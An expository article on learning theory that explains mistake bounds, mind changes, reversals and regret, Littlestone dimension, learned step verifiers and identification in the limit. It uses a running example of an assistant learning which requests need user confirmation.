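# Bounds on mistakes, mind changes and reversals in AI systems that revise their beliefs, preferences or rules

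## What counts as an error, a mind change and a reversal

A mistake bound is a limit, fixed before a learning system starts, on the number of wrong answers it will ever give. Mistake bounds are part of learning theory, which studies what a system can learn from data and how quickly. Related results limit how often a system changes its view or returns to a view it had dropped. The standard treatment of mistake bounds, Littlestone's *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988), deals with a system that sorts examples into two classes.

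The same counts matter in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with people's values, because a person has to notice and correct each error. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) defines a learning problem in which the agent should need as few of these corrections as possible. The agent works for one person through a long series of tasks. Each task has its own stated goal, such as parking a car, and the person also has standards that apply to all tasks and are hard to write down, such as courtesy to other drivers. If the agent parks the car but blocks in the cars beside it, it meets the goal but breaks the standard, and the person has to correct it by demonstrating the right behaviour.

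### The protocol

Learning of this sort runs in rounds. In each round, the system receives a case, answers or acts, gets feedback, and may revise its view before the next case. In Littlestone's version, the learner receives a description of a case, responds 0 or 1, and is then told whether the response was correct. There is no separate training phase, so every wrong answer counts, including one on the first case.

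The feedback differs between versions. When there are only two possible answers, learning that one is wrong reveals the right one. In Amin and colleagues' problem, the person compares the agent's plan with the best plan for the task and stays silent if the shortfall is below a tolerance, written ε. Only a larger shortfall counts as a mistake, and the person then gives a demonstration. The learner in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) gets less feedback. It outputs a string, then sees some valid string of the language it is learning, and never finds out whether its own string was valid. The number of mistakes is still definite, but only an observer who knows the language could count them.

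The running example is an assistant that handles ten types of request: replying to an email, accepting a calendar invitation, deleting a file, making a purchase, paying a bill, booking travel, sharing a document, posting in public, installing software and changing an account setting. For each type, the user wants either "confirm first" or "go ahead". A rule assigns one of these two answers to each type, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible rules. The hypothesis class is the set of rules that the system considers, here all 1,024. The target is the rule that the user has in mind. Suppose it is "go ahead" for emails and invitations and "confirm first" for the other eight types.

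Suppose also that the assistant remembers the right answer for every type it has met. For all other types, it adopts the answer the user wanted most recently, or "go ahead" before the first round. The table shows eight rounds, with running totals on the right.

| Round | Request | Assistant's answer | User wants | Answer for unmet types afterwards | Mistakes | Mind changes | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
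| 1 | Reply to an email | go ahead | go ahead | go ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Delete a file | go ahead | confirm first | confirm first | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Accept an invitation | confirm first | go ahead | go ahead | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Make a purchase | go ahead | confirm first | confirm first | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | Reply to an email | go ahead | go ahead | go ahead | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | Delete a file | confirm first | confirm first | confirm first | 3 | 5 | 4 |
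| 7 | Accept an invitation | go ahead | go ahead | go ahead | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | Make a purchase | confirm first | confirm first | confirm first | 3 | 7 | 6 |

### The counts

A mistake is a round in which the system's output is wrong according to the target. The assistant makes three mistakes. Holding a wrong rule is not a mistake unless the rule produces a wrong output. After round 5 the assistant holds a rule that is wrong about six request types, but makes no mistakes on the next three requests because they are of types it has already met.

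A mind change is a round that leaves the system with a different hypothesis. The textbook section *Mind Change Complexity* defines it as the abandonment of a scientific conjecture. *Teachers, Learners and Oracles* (2015) counts mind changes as the number of i for which g(i) ≠ g(i+1), where g(i) is the i-th hypothesis. The assistant has seven mind changes. A system can eventually learn its target with no limit on this number, so some researchers treat keeping it low as a separate goal. In *Mind Change Efficient Learning*, Luo and Schulte ask for a learner that minimizes mind changes over the whole problem and also from any later point, given the evidence so far.

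A reversal is a change of view that undoes an earlier one. The table counts a reversal whenever the assistant restores, for at least one request type, an answer that it had given up, which happens six times. A stricter count would include only the three returns to a complete earlier rule, in rounds 6, 7 and 8. *Classifying different criteria for learning algebraic structures* (2024) describes two kinds of learner that avoid such behaviour. A decisive learner never returns to a conjecture that it has abandoned, and a non-U-shaped learner never abandons a correct one. The assistant is neither. After round 4 its rule is right for all ten types, six of them by luck, and in round 5 it drops that rule after a correct answer. In the paper's setting, the learner has to work out which structure in a family its data describe. A decisive learner can learn any family there that a non-U-shaped learner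 can, so a ban on returning to abandoned conjectures rules out no family that can be learned without abandoning a correct one.

Some systems hold a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, instead of a single rule. A credence moves a little in almost every round, so counting every movement would be useless. In *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales*, Leike and Hutter (2014) set a minimum size α and count only alternating falls and rises of at least that size. For example, suppose α is 0.3 and a system has a credence of 0.8 that the user wants confirmation before travel bookings. If the credence falls to 0.4 and later climbs to 0.75, that is one reversal. Leike and Hutter would count two alternations, one for the fall and one for the rise. A drift from 0.75 to 0.8 and back doesn't count because both movements are smaller than α.

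Regret is the system's total loss minus that of a comparison policy, usually the best fixed one in hindsight. If each wrong answer adds one unit of loss, the assistant has lost three units and the user's own rule would have lost none, so the regret is three. Regret equals the number of mistakes whenever some candidate fits all the feedback, as *Littlestone Classes are Privately Online Learnable* (2021) points out. The two numbers differ if the user accidentally clicks "go ahead" on the purchase in round 8. According to the feedback, the assistant has then lost four units. The best fixed rule loses one, because rounds 4 and 8 contradict each other, so the regret is still three. A system can also have low regret and make many errors. If the user answered at random, the best fixed rule would do badly, and a system with zero regret could be wrong about half the time.

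The time of last mistake is the round after which the system is never wrong again. In the table it appears to be round 4, but a finite record can't confirm this, because the request after round 7 could have been a bill, which the assistant would have got wrong. The number of mistakes can never exceed the time of the last one, and it can be far smaller. Kleinberg and colleagues show this with two candidate languages that have exactly n strings in common. While unused common strings remain, the learner can safely output one. When they run out, it must guess, and an opponent can make the guess wrong. That single mistake falls in round n + 1, and n can be arbitrarily large. *Polynomial-Time Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) concludes that in practice the wait for the last mistake can be infeasibly long.

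A bound on mistakes limits how many answers a supervisor must correct, but not how many they must check. Someone whose assistant can make at most ten mistakes, and has made seven, still has to look at every answer. Amin and colleagues accept that the person must judge each of the agent's plans, but argue that this burden is reasonable because a yes or no is enough. They also argue that a shortfall the person fails to notice should not count as a mistake. This makes the mathematics easier, but the count then depends on how observant the person is, and an unnoticed error can still do harm.

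### Systems that revise only when they are wrong

Four of the assistant's seven mind changes followed correct answers. A system could be designed not to make such changes. Littlestone and Mesterharm, in *An Apobayesian Relative of Winnow*, call a learner mistake-driven if its internal state changes only after a mistake. The more common word is "conservative", which *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) defines in terms of the learner's predictor. The predictor may change after a round only if it got that round's case wrong. Such a system changes its mind at most once per mistake, so any bound on its mistakes also bounds its mind changes. It may make fewer mind changes than mistakes, since it can keep its rule after a mistake.

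No such limit holds for a system that revises at other times. If the user alternates forever between emails and deletions, the excitable assistant will change its mind every round without making another mistake.

An ordinary deterministic learner becomes mistake-driven if it saves its state before each round and restores it whenever its answer turns out to be correct. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) notes that the converted learner keeps the mistake bound of the original. This is because the rounds that change its state form a valid sequence of cases on which the original learner would have erred every time.

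But the conversion preserves only the bound. On the same eight requests, the converted assistant forgets round 1 because its answer was correct, so it treats the email in round 5 as a new type. Its answer for new types at that point is "confirm first", which is wrong. In total, it makes four mistakes, four mind changes and three reversals, compared with three, seven and six before the conversion, so the user sees fewer changes but has to correct one more mistake.

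Whether it is better to update only after mistakes depends on the problem. Littlestone and Mesterharm compared a Bayesian learner, which updates its probabilities after every round, with a version that updates only after mistakes. They ran simulations of 10,000 trials and averaged the results over 30 runs. Each case had 20 yes-or-no attributes, and the Bayesian learner initially assumed that only one of them mattered. It made fewer mistakes than the mistake-driven version when that assumption was true, but more when five attributes mattered.

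### What the guarantees assume

A setting is realizable when some member of the hypothesis class fits all the feedback. Suppose the user wants confirmation only for purchases above fifty dollars. Each of the 1,024 rules gives a single answer for all purchases, so each will eventually conflict with her feedback. A larger class can fix this by splitting every request type into a cheap and an expensive case. There are then twenty answers to learn and 2^20, or about a million, candidate rules.

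Theorists call the setting agnostic when they do not assume that any candidate fits. Lu (2023) explains in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* that a finite number of errors then cannot be guaranteed, even for a class that is easy to learn in the realizable setting. The usual aim is regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, typically like √T. Ignoring constants, √T regret means about 100 excess errors over 10,000 rounds and about 1,000 over a million, so the excess per round shrinks towards zero while the total keeps growing.

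Realizability can also fail when the target is in the class but the feedback is false. After the accidental click in round 8, a system that strikes out every rule that conflicts with the feedback has struck out all 1,024, including the right one.

Most of the guarantees also require a target that does not change. Littlestone assumes one target function for the entire sequence. Lu describes a looser game in which the opponent does not choose a target at the start and may choose each answer after seeing the system's prediction, as long as some candidate still fits everything revealed so far. A single rule therefore always explains the whole record, as it would with an unchanging target. Lu shows that one limit can cover all targets in this game exactly when it can with a target fixed in advance. The target does change if in January a user wants confirmation for travel and by June she has stopped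 caring. Her January feedback was true when she gave it but is misleading by June.

People may not fit these assumptions well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that aligning AI with a person's "rewards" assumes that preferences are static, complete and independent of context. Dependence on context causes the fifty-dollar problem, and a richer class can represent some of that dependence. Incomplete preferences are harder to accommodate. If the user has no settled view about public posts, there is no target against which to measure mistakes on that type of request.

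All these counts give every mistake the same weight, so asking for confirmation unnecessarily counts as much as permanently deleting a file.

Finally, guarantees differ in how firmly they hold. Littlestone's bounds are worst-case, meaning that he takes the maximum number of mistakes over every target in the class and every sequence of cases, even one chosen by an opponent. Nobody can tell from such a bound when the mistakes will come, since the opponent can repeat a familiar case for as long as he likes before he presents a new one. A worst-case bound can also be either uniform, with one number for all targets, or dependent on the target. If it depends on the target, as in the results that Lu studies, the number of mistakes is finite for each target but may have no common ceiling, and a user who does not know the target cannot know the number either.

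A guarantee in expectation limits the average number of mistakes. A deterministic assistant can be made to err the first time it meets each request type, so the best worst-case bound for the example is ten. An assistant that tosses a fair coin for each new type, and remembers the answer afterwards, errs five times on average if it meets all ten types and the user's wishes do not depend on the coin. It can still err ten times, with probability 1/1,024. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) works out the best average for learners that may randomize and the best worst-case number for those that may not. An expected two mistakes guarantees only that the chance of twenty or more is at most one in ten. A guarantee in probability limits the chance of a bad run directly, by setting a number of mistakes and a maximum probability of exceeding it.

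Both of these depend on where the randomness comes from. The system flips the coin itself, so its designer can make sure that the coin is fair. In one of Lu's settings, the cases are instead drawn independently from one unknown distribution, and the limit on errors holds with probability one. That guarantee is lost if the user's mix of requests shifts from month to month. Leike and Hutter's limits on credence reversals use the believer's own probabilities. They bound how often a system should expect to reverse itself if the world behaves as its prior beliefs describe, and a system with poor prior beliefs may reverse itself far more often.

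## Mistake bounds when the right rule is fixed and feedback is true

Suppose the user's rule never changes, it is one of the candidates the system considers, and every correction is true. The system can then discard any rule that conflicts with the feedback without losing the right one. The number of mistakes it makes depends on how it answers while several candidates remain.

### The halving algorithm

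The halving algorithm puts each answer to a vote:

1. Start with a list of all N candidate rules.
2. When a case arrives, check which answer each rule on the list would give, and go with the majority. In a tie, either answer will do.
3. When the feedback arrives, delete every rule that would have given the wrong answer.

If the majority is wrong, at least half the rules on the list are wrong, so step 3 removes at least half of them. After M mistakes, at most N/2^M rules remain. The user's own rule always stays on the list, so N/2^M is at least 1, and M is at most log2 N.

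The ten-request assistant has 1,024 candidate rules, so it makes at most ten mistakes with this algorithm. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee fewer. The 1,024 rules include every combination of answers, so an opponent can declare the first answer on every request type wrong and still be consistent with one of the rules. For the same reason, the user's answer about emails gives the assistant no information about purchases, and the vote on every new request type is a tie.

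The bound grows slowly with the number of candidate rules. The larger class that solved the fifty-dollar problem has about a million rules, but it raises the bound only from 10 to 20. A designer who doubts that the class contains the user's rule can therefore make the class much larger while adding only a few mistakes to the bound. Weighted majority, a variant that reduces a rule's vote instead of deleting the rule, is meant for feedback that may be false.

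### The mistake tree

The bound log2 N can be much too high. Suppose the assistant knows that the user wants confirmation for exactly one of the ten request types. There are ten candidate rules, and log2 10 is about 3.3, so the halving argument gives a limit of three mistakes. But an assistant that says "go ahead" until the user corrects it will be wrong at most once. The same is true with infinitely many request types, where log2 N gives no limit.

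Littlestone found the exact limit by looking at how the candidates disagree. As a small example, suppose that requests have a severity of 1, 2 or 3 and that the user wants confirmation from some level upward. There are four possible rules: confirm from level 1, from level 2, from level 3, or never. They fit on a tree of cases:

```
                        severity 2
                 /                      \
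          confirm first               go ahead
               |                         |
          severity 1                severity 3
          /        \                /        \
     confirm    go ahead       confirm    go ahead
      first         |           first         |
        |           |             |           |
      from 1      from 2        from 3      never
```

Each path from top to bottom is a series of answers, and the rule at the end of the path gives those answers. A class of rules "shatters" a tree if, for every path, it contains a rule that gives that path's answers. A complete tree is one whose paths all have the same length, and the Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of the deepest complete tree it shatters. The four rules here have dimension 2. They can't shatter a complete tree of depth 3, which has eight paths and so needs eight different rules.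 In general, shattering a complete tree of depth d takes at least 2^d rules, so the dimension of a class of N rules is at most log2 N.

An opponent can use such a tree to force mistakes. He presents the case at the top, waits for the learner's answer, declares the other answer correct, and follows that branch to the next case. If the tree has depth d, the learner makes d mistakes in d rounds, and the rule at the end of the path fits every answer the opponent declared correct. Therefore, no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer mistakes than the Littlestone dimension.

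Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm guarantees that there will be no more. It resembles halving, but it compares dimensions instead of counting votes:

1. Keep the set V of all rules that fit the feedback so far.
2. When a case arrives, split V into the rules that answer 0 and the rules that answer 1.
3. Work out the Littlestone dimension of both sets, and give the answer of the set with the higher dimension. If one set is empty, give the other set's answer.
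4. When the feedback arrives, keep only the set that answered correctly.

Suppose that V has dimension d. The two sets can't both have dimension d, because each would then shatter a tree of depth d, and placing those two trees below the current case would make a tree of depth d + 1 that V shatters. When the algorithm is wrong, the set with the lower dimension remains, and that dimension is at most d − 1. So each mistake reduces the dimension by at least one. Correct answers never increase it, and it can't fall below zero, so the algorithm makes at most d mistakes.

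The two algorithms can make different predictions. For example, an assistant's users might come in two kinds. Careful spenders want confirmation for purchases, may or may not want it for bills and for travel, and don't want it for anything else, which makes four possible rules. All other users want it for exactly one of the nine types other than purchases, which makes nine rules. When the first purchase arrives, halving follows the majority, nine rules to four, and goes ahead without asking. If the user is a careful spender, that is a mistake, and an opponent can force two more on bills and travel, for a total of three. The four rules have dimension 2 and the nine have dimension 1, so the Standard Optimal Algorithm asks for confirmation. It can then make at most one more mistake if asking was wrong, or two if asking was right, so its total is at most two.

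### Learning a threshold

Now suppose that severity runs from 1 to 1,023. There are 1,024 possible thresholds, including "never confirm".

One assistant starts by asking for confirmation every time, and raises its threshold by one level whenever the user says the question was unnecessary. If the user never wants to be asked, and requests arrive in order of severity, this assistant is wrong at level 1, moves its threshold to 2, is wrong at level 2, and so on, for a total of 1,023 mistakes.

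Another assistant uses binary search. It keeps track of which thresholds are still possible and uses the middle one to answer. This is the halving algorithm again, because thresholds at or below the request's severity call for confirming and higher ones call for going ahead, so the middle threshold gives the majority answer. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining thresholds, so after ten mistakes only one is left. On the sequence where the cautious assistant makes 1,023 mistakes, binary search makes at most one.

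Ten is also the Littlestone dimension of this class. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, credit Maass and Turán with the proof that binary search is optimal for thresholds. They also show that the dimensions of a rule's parts add up when the parts are independent. So if each of the ten request types had its own severity threshold, the best bound would be 100.

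If severity can be any number between 0 and 1, the number of mistakes has no finite bound. The opponent presents a request with severity 0.5 and declares the answer wrong, which leaves either the thresholds above 0.5 or those up to 0.5. He can repeat this indefinitely with the midpoint of the remaining range, because some threshold always fits. Rounding the score restores a bound. A score with six decimal places has about a million levels and allows 19 mistakes, and each further decimal place adds three or four.

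Yet thresholds on a continuous scale are easy to learn from random samples. After n random requests, the threshold must lie between the most severe request that the user didn't want to confirm and the least severe one that she did. The assistant can be wrong about the next request only if that request falls in this gap. In that case, the new request is the closest of all n + 1 to the threshold on its side. At most two requests can be the closest on their side, and each of the n + 1 is equally likely to have arrived last, so the chance of a mistake is at most 2/(n + 1). After 199 requests it is at most 1%. These chances add up to fewer than 20 expected mistakes in 10,000 requests, whereas an opponent choosing the requests could have forced 10,000.

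Learning from random samples depends on a different measure, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases on which the rules can produce every combination of answers. It is 1 for thresholds, because no threshold requires confirmation for a milder request but not for a more severe one. A designer who wants a mistake bound on a continuous scale must therefore either round the scale or assume something about how requests arrive.

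### Learning a band

Many monitoring systems sound an alarm when a reading falls inside a band, so a learner must find both ends of the band. Daga and Ramu prove that the exact mistake bound for 1,023 levels is 18, compared with the 20 that two binary searches would suggest.

The formula uses the sequence 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 14, 20, 28, ..., where every number from 10 onward is twice the number two places before it. For m levels, the Littlestone dimension is the position, counting from zero, of the largest number in the sequence that is no larger than m + 1. With seven levels, for example, that number is 7, at position 4, so the best learner makes at most four mistakes. The theorem assumes a single fixed band, a finite number of levels and true feedback after every answer. For several bands, once there are enough levels, each doubling of the scale adds exactly one mistake per endpoint.

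The obvious way to learn a band is to answer "outside" until a case turns out to be inside, and then search for each end separately. With 1,023 levels, an opponent can force this learner into 19 mistakes, one more than necessary. An opponent can also force one extra mistake on about half of all scales with fewer than 100,000 levels. To avoid it, a learner sometimes has to guess "inside" before it has seen any case inside the band.

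The optimal learner does better in the worst case, but it can make more mistakes on average. Daga and Ramu also ran both learners on randomly chosen bands, with the levels in random order. With 1,023 levels, the obvious learner made 6.8 mistakes on average and the optimal one made 9.0. A designer who doesn't expect an opponent may prefer the obvious learner.

### Randomising the answers

An opponent can force a deterministic learner to make a mistake in every round because he can predict its answers. If the learner randomizes, the opponent may know the probability of each answer, but he must fix the correct answer before the learner's answer is drawn. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* gives the lowest expected number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee under these conditions. It is half the expected length of a random walk down a tree that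 the class shatters, where a fair coin toss picks the branch at each case and the tree is the one that makes the expected length greatest. The tree's paths may differ in length.

On a complete tree of depth d, every walk has length d, so the opponent can force an average of at least d/2 mistakes. Randomising can therefore reduce mistakes by at most half. For the 1,024 thresholds, Daga and Ramu calculate that it halves them, from 10 to an average of exactly 5. For bands on 1,023 levels, their results put the average between 9.36 and 10, compared with 18 for a deterministic learner.

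In other classes, randomizing prevents almost no mistakes. If the user wants confirmation for exactly one of ten request types, the opponent's best tree asks about the types one after another. The walk ends at the first "confirm first" answer. Its expected length is just under 2, so the best average is just under one mistake, while the deterministic assistant that always goes ahead makes at most one. Few users would also want an assistant to toss a coin before deleting a file, an objection that the mistake count doesn't reflect.

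### Bounds that nobody can compute

The Standard Optimal Algorithm has to compute two Littlestone dimensions in every round, which can take a huge amount of computation. A direct search tries each possible case at the top of the tree, then each possible case below both branches, and so on. With 1,000 cases and 1,024 rules, the tree can be ten levels deep, so a single path can involve about 1,000^10, or 10^30, combinations of cases.

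Better methods exist, but probably none is fast. Assuming the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used but unproven claim that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve, Manurangsi and Rubinstein proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the dimension to within a constant factor when the input is a complete table of cases and rules. So although a finite class always has a best mistake bound, computing it may be impractical. In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) apply this result to language models and argue that the number of mistakes a model will make on restricted requests may be unpredictable. In their view, this also hinders attackers, who could not predict how to break the model's alignment.

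The hardness result concerns classes in general and can be avoided in particular cases. The bound log2 N always holds but may be loose. If exactly one of a million request types needs confirmation, the bound is 19 mistakes, but a learner can guarantee at most one. Classes with a simple structure, such as thresholds and bands, can have exact formulas, and Daga and Ramu's optimal band learner needs only about log m steps per round.

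A learner can also avoid computing dimensions by repeatedly asking for any rule that fits all the feedback so far. Daga and Ramu cite work by Kozachinskiy and Steifer showing that such a learner can limit its mistakes to the order of 256^d, where d is the Littlestone dimension, but can't guarantee fewer than 3^d. For d = 10, the lower figure is 59,049, so the bound is finite but has little practical value.

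### Learning to reason step by step

Language models often write a chain of thought, or intermediate steps, before answering. If every step depends on the ones before it, a learner might need more corrections for longer chains. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) work out when this happens in *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

In their model, an unknown rule takes a string of text and produces the next token, a small unit of text. The token is added to the string and the rule runs again, for M steps in total. The learner sees the starting string and predicts the last token, and only an error in that prediction counts as a mistake. The learner then sees either the entire chain of M tokens or just the last one.

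If the learner sees the entire chain, the number of mistakes is at most the Littlestone dimension of the rules for producing a single token, regardless of the chain's length. The proof extends the one for the Standard Optimal Algorithm. The learner groups the remaining rules by the chain each would produce, and predicts the last token of the group with the highest dimension. No two groups can both have the full dimension, because their trees would then join into a deeper one. If the prediction is wrong, the true chain belongs to another group, so the dimension of the remaining rules falls by at least one.

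If the learner sees only the last token of a chain, the number of mistakes can grow slowly with the chain's length, M. For rules of dimension d, Doron-Arad and colleagues prove an upper bound on the order of d·log(dM) mistakes, and they construct classes of rules for which the learner must make on the order of d·log M. Making the chain a thousand times longer therefore adds only some multiple of d to the bound.

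Seeing the full chain can also reduce computing time. For rules that compare a weighted sum of the last n bits with a threshold, both kinds of feedback allow a bound on the order of n² mistakes. But if a standard assumption about the hardness of learning certain circuits is true, no learner that sees only the last token can achieve a polynomial mistake bound in polynomial time. With the full chain, a fast learner can keep its mistakes to slightly more than n².

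These results assume that the same string always leads to the same next token, but language models usually pick tokens at random from a distribution. Doron-Arad and colleagues show that this randomness can make learning much harder when the chain is hidden. They describe a pair of random rules that a learner can easily tell apart by predicting single tokens, with regret that stays below a constant. If the learner sees only the last of M tokens, its expected regret can grow like 2^M over a run of about 4^M rounds.

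### Verifying each step

A learned verifier, a model that checks the steps in a chain of thought, makes a soundness mistake when it accepts a bad step and a completeness mistake when it rejects a good one. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) give separate bounds for the two. They note that a rejected step usually only requires another attempt, while a wrongly accepted step may lead to further errors. Besides checking logic, a verifier could learn which actions a user considers acceptable. The assistant would then make a soundness mistake by going ahead when the user wanted to confirm, and a completeness mistake by asking unnecessarily.

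In each round, the verifier receives a problem and a chain of steps, and must either accept the chain or point to the first bad step. An expert then reveals the first bad step, if there is one. Balcan and colleagues assume that at least one of the N verifiers in the class always agrees with the expert. A step-by-step majority vote then makes at most log2 N mistakes, by the halving argument.

A verifier that must never accept a bad step can make many more mistakes. It has to reject whenever any remaining candidate would reject, so a mistake may eliminate only one candidate, and the total can reach N − 1. For this reason, the cautious assistant with the severity threshold could ask 1,023 unnecessary questions, though it never went ahead against the user's wishes.

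Allowing a few soundness mistakes can greatly reduce the limit on total mistakes. Balcan and colleagues define a version of the Littlestone dimension that gives the smallest possible total number of mistakes when up to k soundness mistakes are allowed. Their algorithm compares how hard the remaining problem would be after a wrong rejection, which leaves k unchanged, and after a wrong acceptance, which reduces k by one. When k = 1, the total for N candidates is at most the largest m for which 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 does not exceed N. For the 1,024 thresholds, this reduces the limit from 1,023 to 44, and allowing two soundness mistakes reduces it to 18.

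The number of extra mistakes that strict caution can cause depends on the class. Strict caution doesn't raise the bound for the original ten-request assistant, which can ask about each type the first time it comes up and make at most ten mistakes, all of them harmless. If exactly one type needs confirmation, a strictly cautious assistant can ask nine unnecessary questions, while an assistant that may go ahead wrongly once makes only that mistake. In one infinite class that Balcan and colleagues study, the best ordinary bound is d − 1 mistakes, but no finite bound exists for a verifier with an allowance below d − 1. A designer who wants "as few bad approvals as possible" therefore needs to know how many other mistakes that could add in the class being used.

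A verifier with such bounds can also improve the system that writes the steps. A generator with a 50% chance of producing a good next step completes a chain of 20 good steps about once in a million attempts. If a verifier checks every step and the generator tries again after each rejection, 16 tries per step are enough to find all 20 with 99% probability, provided that the verifier makes no mistakes. Balcan and colleagues prove that a learned verifier can come close to this. The combined system outputs either a solution or "I don't know". Its rate of wrong solutions depends on the verifier's soundness bound, and is zero if the verifier never accepts a bad step. The number of training problems needed grows with the total mistake bound, so a very cautious verifier may need far more of them. The guarantee covers new problems from the same source as the training problems, and requires that the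 generator have a reasonable chance of finding a good next step.

The training must also be interactive. A learner that only imitates recordings of a perfect verifier may wrongly reject a good step, which can push the generator into behaviour that never occurs in the recordings, where the learner may then accept a bad step. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which an imitator trained on m recordings either rejects good steps at a constant rate or accepts bad ones at a rate on the order of d/m, where d is the VC dimension of the class. A learner that receives corrections on its own decisions reduces the rate of bad acceptances to about 1/m, ignoring logarithmic factors.

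## Counting mind changes when no number can be fixed in advance

For many problems, no bound on mind changes can be fixed in advance, but a learner may still be able to guarantee that it will change its mind only finitely often and then keep the right hypothesis. E. Mark Gold proposed this standard for language learning in 1967 and called it identification in the limit. In Gold's definition, as *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) gives it, the learner sees strings from an unknown language one at a time and guesses a language after each. It succeeds if, from some round on, its guess is right and never changes. A class of languages is learnable in the limit if a single learner succeeds on every language in the class, whatever the order of the strings.

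### Right in the end, but never sure

Two years before Gold, Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked what a machine can decide if only its last answer has to be correct. One example is whether a computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can settle this for every program and announce when it has finished. But a machine can answer "no", run the program, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The machine changes its answer at most once, and its last answer is always correct. If the program runs forever, the machine is right from the start, but nobody watching it can tell. Putnam wrote that we are "never sure" that we have the correct answer. The same is true of learning in the limit, because nothing shows that a mind change was the last.

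Putnam called questions of this kind trial-and-error predicates and worked out which questions qualify. If the true answer is yes, some number must pass every test in an endless series for "yes", each of which a computer can check. If the answer is no, some number must pass every test in a similar series for "no". The machine tries 0, 1, 2 and so on, moving to the next number when the current one has failed a test in each series. It eventually reaches the smallest number that passes every test in one series, and stays there. How often it changes its answer depends on how many numbers fail first, and it may be impossible to set a limit on that in advance.

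### Convergence without a bound

Suppose the user is willing to share her calendar with certain people, and the assistant finds out who they are only by seeing whom she shares it with. The set of people is finite but can be of any size. The assistant always guesses that the set consists of exactly the people it has seen so far. Each new person causes a mind change, and once the last one has appeared, the guess is right and stays right. So the assistant can learn every finite set in the limit.

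No finite number bounds this learner's mind changes, and no other learner can do better. An opponent can wait until the learner's guess is exactly the set of people shown so far, then show another person, and repeat this any number of times. A learner that never makes this guess is wrong forever if no other person comes. Experience doesn't help either, because after fifty people there is still no fixed limit on how many more may come.

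Adding one more candidate, that the user is willing to share with anyone, makes the class impossible to learn even in the limit. In Gold's argument, an opponent shows new people until the learner guesses "anyone", repeats the people already shown until the learner returns to a finite set, and then shows new people again. If the learner ever stops switching between the two kinds of guess, the opponent continues his current step and the learner stays wrong forever. If the learner always switches, it never settles on "anyone", which is the right answer because the opponent eventually shows every possible person.

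Dana Angluin found in 1980 which classes avoid this problem. Every candidate must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its members that no candidate strictly inside it fully contains. A finite set is its own tell-tale, but "anyone" has none, because any finite set of people is itself a smaller candidate. The condition rules out even simple classes, such as the regular languages, those that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* adds that tell-tales are not enough, because the learner also needs a way to find them. A learner has an easier task if it only has to produce new acceptable examples, without identifying the whole set.

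### Bounds from nested hypotheses

The opponent in the calendar example uses a chain of sets, each inside the next. *Teachers, Learners and Oracles* uses the same method to prove that some families take many mind changes to learn. The opponent shows members of the smallest set until the learner guesses that set, which the learner must eventually do because it could be the target. These examples also belong to the next set, so the opponent can then show members of that set until the learner guesses it, and so on up the chain. A chain of k + 1 sets therefore forces at least k mind changes. The class of finite sets contains chains of every length, but some infinite classes have only short chains.

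Vector subspaces are an example. In three dimensions, a subspace is either the origin alone, a line through the origin, a plane through the origin, or the whole space. There are infinitely many lines and planes. Luo and Schulte consider a learner that sees vectors from an unknown subspace and always guesses the smallest subspace that contains them all:

| Vector seen | Guess | Mind changes so far | Changes still possible |
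|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | the origin | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 0, 0) | a line | 1 | 2 |
| (3, 0, 0) | the same line | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 2, 0) | a plane | 2 | 1 |
| (4, −1, 0) | the same plane | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 5) | the whole space | 3 | 0 |

The guess changes only when a new vector lies outside the guessed subspace, and each change raises the subspace's dimension by at least one, so in n dimensions the learner changes its mind at most n times. No learner can guarantee fewer, because the origin, a line, a plane and so on up to the whole space form a chain of n + 1 sets. The guess eventually becomes certain to be final if the target is the whole space, but not if the target is a plane, because the last column then stays at 1 forever.

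Luo and Schulte point to a use of this method in particle physics, where the observed reactions span a subspace and the task is to find the conservation laws behind them. The theories physicists have accepted appear to match the learner's guesses.

### A counter that starts above every finite number

Some problems have no bound on mind changes at the start but have one once the learner has seen some data. Suppose a user accepts only meetings that come with at least a certain number of days' notice, and the assistant sees only the meetings she accepts. The candidate rules are "at least 0 days", "at least 1 day", "at least 2 days" and so on without end. The assistant guesses the shortest notice it has seen. Before the first meeting, there is no limit on how many times this guess could change. If the first meeting came with 12 days' notice, the guess can change at most 12 more times, because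 it can only fall and can't go below zero.

Ordinal numbers can express such a bound. They continue the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, ... with ω, a number larger than every finite number, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. A sequence of ordinals that keeps falling must end after finitely many steps, although the step down from ω can lead to any finite number. In *On the Role of Procrastination for Machine Learning*, Freivalds and Smith (1992) used ordinals to limit mind changes. The learner keeps a counter that never rises and must fall with every mind change. In the meeting example, the counter starts at ω, drops to 12 when the first meeting arrives, and then counts down like an ordinary budget.

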